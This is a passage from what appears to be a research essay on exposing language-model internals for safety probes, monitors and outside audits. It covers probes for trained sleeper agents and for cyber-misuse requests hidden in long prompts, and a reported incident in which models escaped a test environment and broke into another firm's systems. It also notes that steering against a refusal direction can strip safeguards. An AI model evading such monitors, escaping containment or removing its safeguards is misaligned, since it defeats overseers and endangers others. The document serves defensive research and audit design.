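| Gradient attribution, and attacks that search for harmful activations | Gradients | Inference mode and kernels without a backward pass |
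| Studies of expert routing | Chosen experts and their weights | Fused expert kernels |
| Probes on recurrent layers | The state after chosen tokens | Chunked prefill kernels |
| Steering, ablation and patching | Write access during the run | Recorded graphs |
| Weight analysis | Weights and their scale factors | Packed low-precision checkpoints |

Some of these methods need very little access. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes read only the residual stream and were trained on generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, they gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to one where it wasn't. But the researchers had planted this behaviour, and a goal that a model picks up by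 itself may be harder to find.

### Probes on production models

Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes in the study read the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model, for every token of the prompt. The researchers did not study probes on the model's answers.

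Reading every token mattered. When the researchers hid a harmful request in a very long prompt full of code, a plain linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. An engine that returns only the last token's vector can't support the second kind of probe.

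Prefix caching is less of a problem for this kind of monitor than the table suggests. The monitor could store the highest score so far with each cached block, along with the data from the last nine tokens that it needs to continue the window. It would then never have to process the cached tokens again.

The ten-token probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, which had an error of 2.04%. Passing the least certain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Training a probe on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much. Prompts were up to about a million tokens long, and the activations of the full training set did not fit in the accelerators' memory. One layer's residual stream for a prompt of that length would take 8 GB at Qwen3-8B's width.

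Anthropic's published system reads much more of the model. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe takes the activations of all layers at once, for every token as the model writes its answer. This sounds expensive, but the score splits into one term per layer:

$$
w \cdot [x^{(1)}; \ldots; x^{(L)}] \;=\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot x^{(\ell)} .
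$$

An engine can therefore add each layer's term to a running total and discard the vector. For Qwen3-8B, this would take about 147,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. The monitor needs to store only one smoothed score between tokens.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that used all the layers, and versions that used fewer did worse. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the full system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues did not test all-layer probes, so it is unclear whether using all the layers would also improve Gemini's probes.

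Anthropic describes these activations as normally "used, then discarded", so reading them takes little extra compute. In earlier work, Anthropic found that a classifier reusing the model's internals, with one layer's worth of added compute, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased compute by about 25%. Probes are now among the safeguards on its most capable models. *Section 3*, which summarizes part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists them as the means of monitoring for cyber misuse.

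Anthropic has also considered changing internals in production. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 announced that the company would covertly limit the model's help with developing frontier AI in about 0.03% of traffic, using methods such as steering vectors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours. The plan at least suggests that its engineers thought they could steer selected requests at production speed.

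### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators usually get far less access than a laboratory's own monitors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that most have *black-box* access, which lets them send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds some internals, such as logits or selected activations. *White-box* access covers all activations and gradients, and lets evaluators change them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and says that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion. Access may also be brief, as when Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

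Government institutes also rely on voluntary agreements. The UK institute receives recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, but no law required developers to provide them as of August 2026.

Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators who can't run a model can study its internals only if someone saved them when the model ran.

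The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, explicitly covers access to internals. Appendix 3.4 of its safety and security chapter requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate model access, including "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". The same sentence covers chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safety measures. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

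The phrase "as appropriate" is broad, because the Code's definition of "appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On their reading, a developer could meet the best-practice standard without showing an evaluator any activations. The wording also doesn't specify which activations to provide, in what number format, or from which copy of the model. A developer could provide residual streams from a research copy that differs from the deployed model, so an evaluator would need a way to check whether the two match.

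The Code is also voluntary, and the European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other means, and that from August 2, 2026 the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by requesting access to them.

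### Nine conventions and who follows them

If developers adopted the conventions below, most of the methods in the first table would remain possible. Few of these come from published recommendations. The rest are inferences from the failures and overhead researchers have run into.

| Convention | Who does something similar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stable names for points in the residual stream | interp-engine, TransformerBridge, nnterp | Lin recommends it |
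| Return types fixed by tests | nnterp, when it loads a model | Inferred |
| A slow reference path checked against production | interp-engine, which checks itself against Transformers | Lin for research engines, inferred for laboratories |
| A full-precision checkpoint or published scales | Qwen publishes both for Qwen3-8B | Inferred |
| Attention kernels that can output queries, keys and the softmax normalizer | FlexAttention for the normalizer, vLLM Hook for queries and keys | Inferred |
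| Capture operators inside recorded graphs, off by default | DMI-Lib, OrigaMI | Inferred from their benchmarks |
| Request and token labels from the scheduler | DMI-Lib, vLLM-Lens, Goodfire | Inferred |
| Routing choices and recurrent states on request | vLLM and SGLang for routing | Inferred |
| Write as well as read access | Garcon, vLLM-Lens, OrigaMI, interp-engine | Charnock and colleagues include it in white-box access |

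### Names and return types

A useful name for an access point has to specify the exact value to be read, its shape, and its data type, as well as its place in the model. For Qwen3-8B, `resid.20` could mean the complete residual sum after layer 20's MLP, before any normalization, with 4,096 bfloat16 numbers per token. A probe or audit script would then work in every engine that follows the convention, and an auditor could request "the residual stream after layer 20" without knowing how the laboratory's code is organized. Lin argues that standard points let researchers compare equivalent internals across models and save production teams from writing special code for each one.

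This adds little work. Somebody has to map each new architecture, and in an engine like vLLM, layers return the residual stream in two parts, so capturing it takes one extra addition per layer. For models with several residual streams, the name must include the stream's number.

Names don't help if the tensor behind them changes, as happened with Transformers 4.54. A short test in the model's own repository would have caught that:

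```python
def test_layer_20(model, tokens):            # 2 prompts of 5 tokens
    seen = {}
    a = model.model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(
        lambda m, args, out: seen.update(out=out))
    b = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda m, args: seen.update(next=args[0]))
    model(tokens)
    a.remove(); b.remove()
    assert seen["out"].shape == (2, 5, 4096)
    assert torch.equal(seen["out"], seen["next"])
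```

The first assertion fails if the layer starts returning a tuple or drops the batch dimension. The second fails if the layer returns something other than what the next layer reads, such as the MLP's output alone. The test takes seconds with a small, randomly initialized model, using that model's width in place of 4,096. Maintainers could still change a return type, but not without noticing that other people depend on it, because they would have to edit the test. They would probably also mention the change in the release notes.

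### A reference path and the weights to run it

A reference path is a plain implementation without fused kernels, compilation or recording, so every value in the model, including gradients, is easy to reach. Without regular comparison with production, it is just another research copy and of little use for audits. At each release, the laboratory would run the same tokens through both and publish the differences at every layer, or at least give them to evaluators.

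The comparison needs little compute. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, a million tokens would take about three minutes on an A100 at 30% of its peak speed. Saving every residual stream from that run would take 303 GB, so it's better to compute the differences layer by layer and keep only summaries. The greater burden is engineering time, because somebody has to add every new architectural feature twice. For laboratories that already keep readable research code for their models, the extra work would mainly be the comparison.

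The reference path should load the same weights as the deployed model, with the same rounding. Evaluators also need the full-precision weights if earlier findings, such as a sparse autoencoder's features, came from them. Storing these takes another 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model. The scales used to round the weights take up almost no space. In Qwen's FP8 version of Qwen3-8B, the 16.8 million weights of one output projection share 1,024 scales. If the model rounds its activations with scales fixed in advance, evaluators need those scales too. For a closed model, "published" can mean available to evaluators inside the laboratory's own system.

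### What attention kernels could write out

An attention kernel could have an option to save the queries, the keys and the softmax normalizer $L_i$, which are enough to recompute any attention weight from the production run.

For Qwen3-8B, the normalizers for all heads and layers take 4.6 KB per token at 32-bit precision. The queries take 295 KB per token, and the keys are already in the KV cache. An engine could therefore save the normalizers whenever capture is on and save queries only for chosen heads.

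The normalizer also helps researchers detect errors. Suppose a researcher rebuilds a row of attention weights but forgets that the head attends to only the last 1,024 tokens. If she applies her own softmax, the weights still sum to 1 despite the mistake. If she uses the kernel's $L_i$ instead, they sum to more than 1, which shows her that her scores don't match the model's.

Kernel developers would have to maintain the option in every version, and few of their customers need it. But training kernels already write $L_i$ for the backward pass, so many kernels would just need to keep an existing output available at inference.

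### Capture inside the engine, with labels

Capture operators inside recorded graphs let a monitor or auditor read the deployed model at close to full speed. Operators that are "off by default" can be either absent unless requested at launch, or present but copying nothing. Leaving them out avoids any overhead for ordinary users. However, adding them for an audit can change which operations the compiler fuses, so the auditor may study a slightly different program from the one users get.

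A reasonable compromise is to keep permanent operators only where the engine already stores the value, such as the residual stream and the head outputs. Operators there shouldn't break up any fusion. Operators for values between fused steps, such as normalized queries before rotation, could be added only when somebody needs them.

Captured rows are of little use without labels. Each row needs a request number, the token's position, the step, and whether the engine accepted the token or discarded it as a rejected draft. The label would take about 24 bytes, 0.3% of the size of one residual-stream vector in Qwen3-8B. With labels, a monitor can follow one conversation through caching and chunked prefill, and an operator can find and delete one customer's activations. The scheduler already has most of this information, but keeping the labels correct takes work, since any change to scheduling,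 caching or speculative decoding can break them without causing an error.

### Routing choices and recurrent states

Engines already record expert choices, and two additions would make these records more useful to auditors. Storing each chosen expert's weight in 16 bits would double the record for Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 1.5 KB per token. Storing the gap in score between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected would add 96 bytes per token and would let a researcher identify which choices rounding could have reversed.

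Recurrent states are much larger, so exporting them routinely makes little sense. The engine would only need to return the state at a requested token and accept an edited state as the starting point for the rest of the text. Prefill kernels generally support both at chunk boundaries, but the engine has to expose these options to the user.

### Write access

Reading a model's internals can reveal that it represents something, but researchers usually have to change the internal values to find out whether the model uses that representation. Charnock and colleagues argue that attacks that alter activations or weights can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting doesn't reveal. An evaluator who can't run such attacks may underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do.

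Write access is also the riskiest convention in the table. Steering against a model's refusal direction can make it answer harmful requests, so anyone who can write to the residual stream could remove a safeguard. Steered keys and values can also reach other users through the prefix cache. A laboratory can limit both risks by offering write access only on a separate copy of the engine, with its own cache and a log of every intervention. The operational cost is then mostly for extra GPUs.

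*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) treats reading and writing as separate types of access for this reason. A laboratory could let an evaluator read activations from live traffic but write only to the isolated copy.

### Is the residual stream enough?

Production monitoring suggests that the residual stream covers most practical needs. The Gemini and Claude probes read little else, and vLLM's developers chose to support it first. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access lie detection needs in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave small neural networks the reply text, then the word probabilities, then one hidden layer after another, starting from the output. The hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and layers farther from it added little. On kinds of lies missing from the training data, more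 access did not always help.

That result seems to be in tension with Anthropic's, where every reduction in the number of layers hurt performance, though the tasks and probes differ. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their scores are only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same access. Since an all-layer linear probe takes so little compute, it seems unwise to preserve access to only one layer based on their experiment.

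The deeper objection from researchers who study circuits is that a probe needs labeled examples of the behaviour it should find, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has none. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found such an objective, while a team with only API access did not. The exercise doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because the first team also had the training data. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers also need to know which heads and neurons are responsible.

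The two sides' access needs may differ less than they seem to. With the residual stream entering a layer for every token, plus that layer's weights, an auditor can recompute everything inside the layer: attention patterns, head outputs, neurons and expert choices. Each layer's recomputation starts from the production model's own values, so rounding errors don't build up across layers, although rounding within a layer can still occasionally change an expert choice. For Qwen3-8B, storing only the residual stream takes 303 KB per token instead of several megabytes.

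The residual stream at every layer is the best single thing to preserve in production if the auditor can also use the weights, because she can then recompute the head and neuron activations from it. Without the weights, she needs the laboratory to supply those activations. Causal experiments on single heads still need write access, but they can run on the reference path.

### Speed and maintenance

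Support for capturing internals adds little overhead when it is switched off, which mostly answers engine developers' usual objection that most users don't need internals and shouldn't bear the overhead. When capture is on, the overhead ranges from a few percent for a handful of values to several hundred percent for all of them, so an operator has to choose what to capture.

Maintenance is harder to dismiss, because each capture point adds another thing that a new kernel, scheduler or number format can break. Commercial users of hidden states and routing choices notice when access to them stops working. Attention normalizers and recurrent states have hardly any commercial users, so support for them will probably decay unless a laboratory decides its audits depend on it and tests it at every release. The code need not be large, as Garcon's roughly 1,000 lines suggest, but someone has to be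 responsible for maintaining it.

Developers can also ask whether the money would be better spent on something other than access. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and larger probes improved fairness audits more than deeper access did. Deeper access was decisive for *manipulation detection*, where the auditor must determine whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Both experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, with five input features in the fairness case, so the results may not apply to language models. They do support checking what a particular audit needs before building the access for it.

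### Copying and misuse

Internals can help a competitor copy a model. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimensions. Residual-stream vectors reveal the width immediately, and they are also good training data for an imitation. The developers of DMI-Lib used hidden states to improve their smaller versions of Qwen3-8B. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven categories of security risk, including theft, manipulation of the model and accidental leaks. They acknowledge that some of these threats are still hypothetical.

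The risk depends heavily on whether the weights leave the laboratory's servers. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent. An evaluator who runs experiments on the laboratory's servers never receives a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend this arrangement, along with temporary accounts, activity logs and, where necessary, on-site work. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and the remaining risks manageable.

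Returning probe scores instead of activations reduces the exposure further, but only if the laboratory limits how many scores an evaluator can request. Each score of a linear probe gives one linear equation in the activation's 4,096 unknown numbers, so an evaluator who can choose the probes could request 4,096 independent scores for the same token and solve for the whole vector. The laboratory should therefore limit the number of different probes per token as well as the total volume of data.

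Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both parties and explores using cryptography and secure hardware to do so. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The EU's Code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. The sentence that forbids this doesn't mention captured activations, although they can carry much of the same information.

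### Fixed conventions or hooks on demand

If a coding agent can read a model's source and write the right hook in a few minutes, there is less reason to persuade every developer to follow the same naming conventions. Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance and expects people to use it through agents by naming the library in their prompts.

But this example also shows how conventions help agents. Lin's agent calls a library with fixed, documented points that other people have checked against several implementations. An agent that writes its own hook has to work out what a tensor contains, and many mistakes produce plausible numbers and no error message, as with the outdated example in NNsight's guide for coding agents. The agent can write tests for its hook, but if it has misunderstood the model, the tests may share the mistake, so it needs reference values from another source.

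Agents are better suited to tasks that support the conventions, such as mapping a new architecture to the standard names or repairing a capture operator after a kernel changes. They can check this work against the reference path and return-type tests. Agents also make rare requests easier to meet. A laboratory doesn't have to permanently support capturing every value in a recurrent layer if an agent can add a capture point when an auditor asks for one.

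On-demand hooks create extra work for security teams, however. For unreleased models, the EU's Code calls for a security review of any software interface that can reach the weights. A fixed capture point needs a review when it changes, but every hook an agent adds is new code running next to the weights. An outside auditor's agent also needs permission to install hooks in a laboratory's engine, so the laboratory has to decide in advance which points are open and who may approve others.
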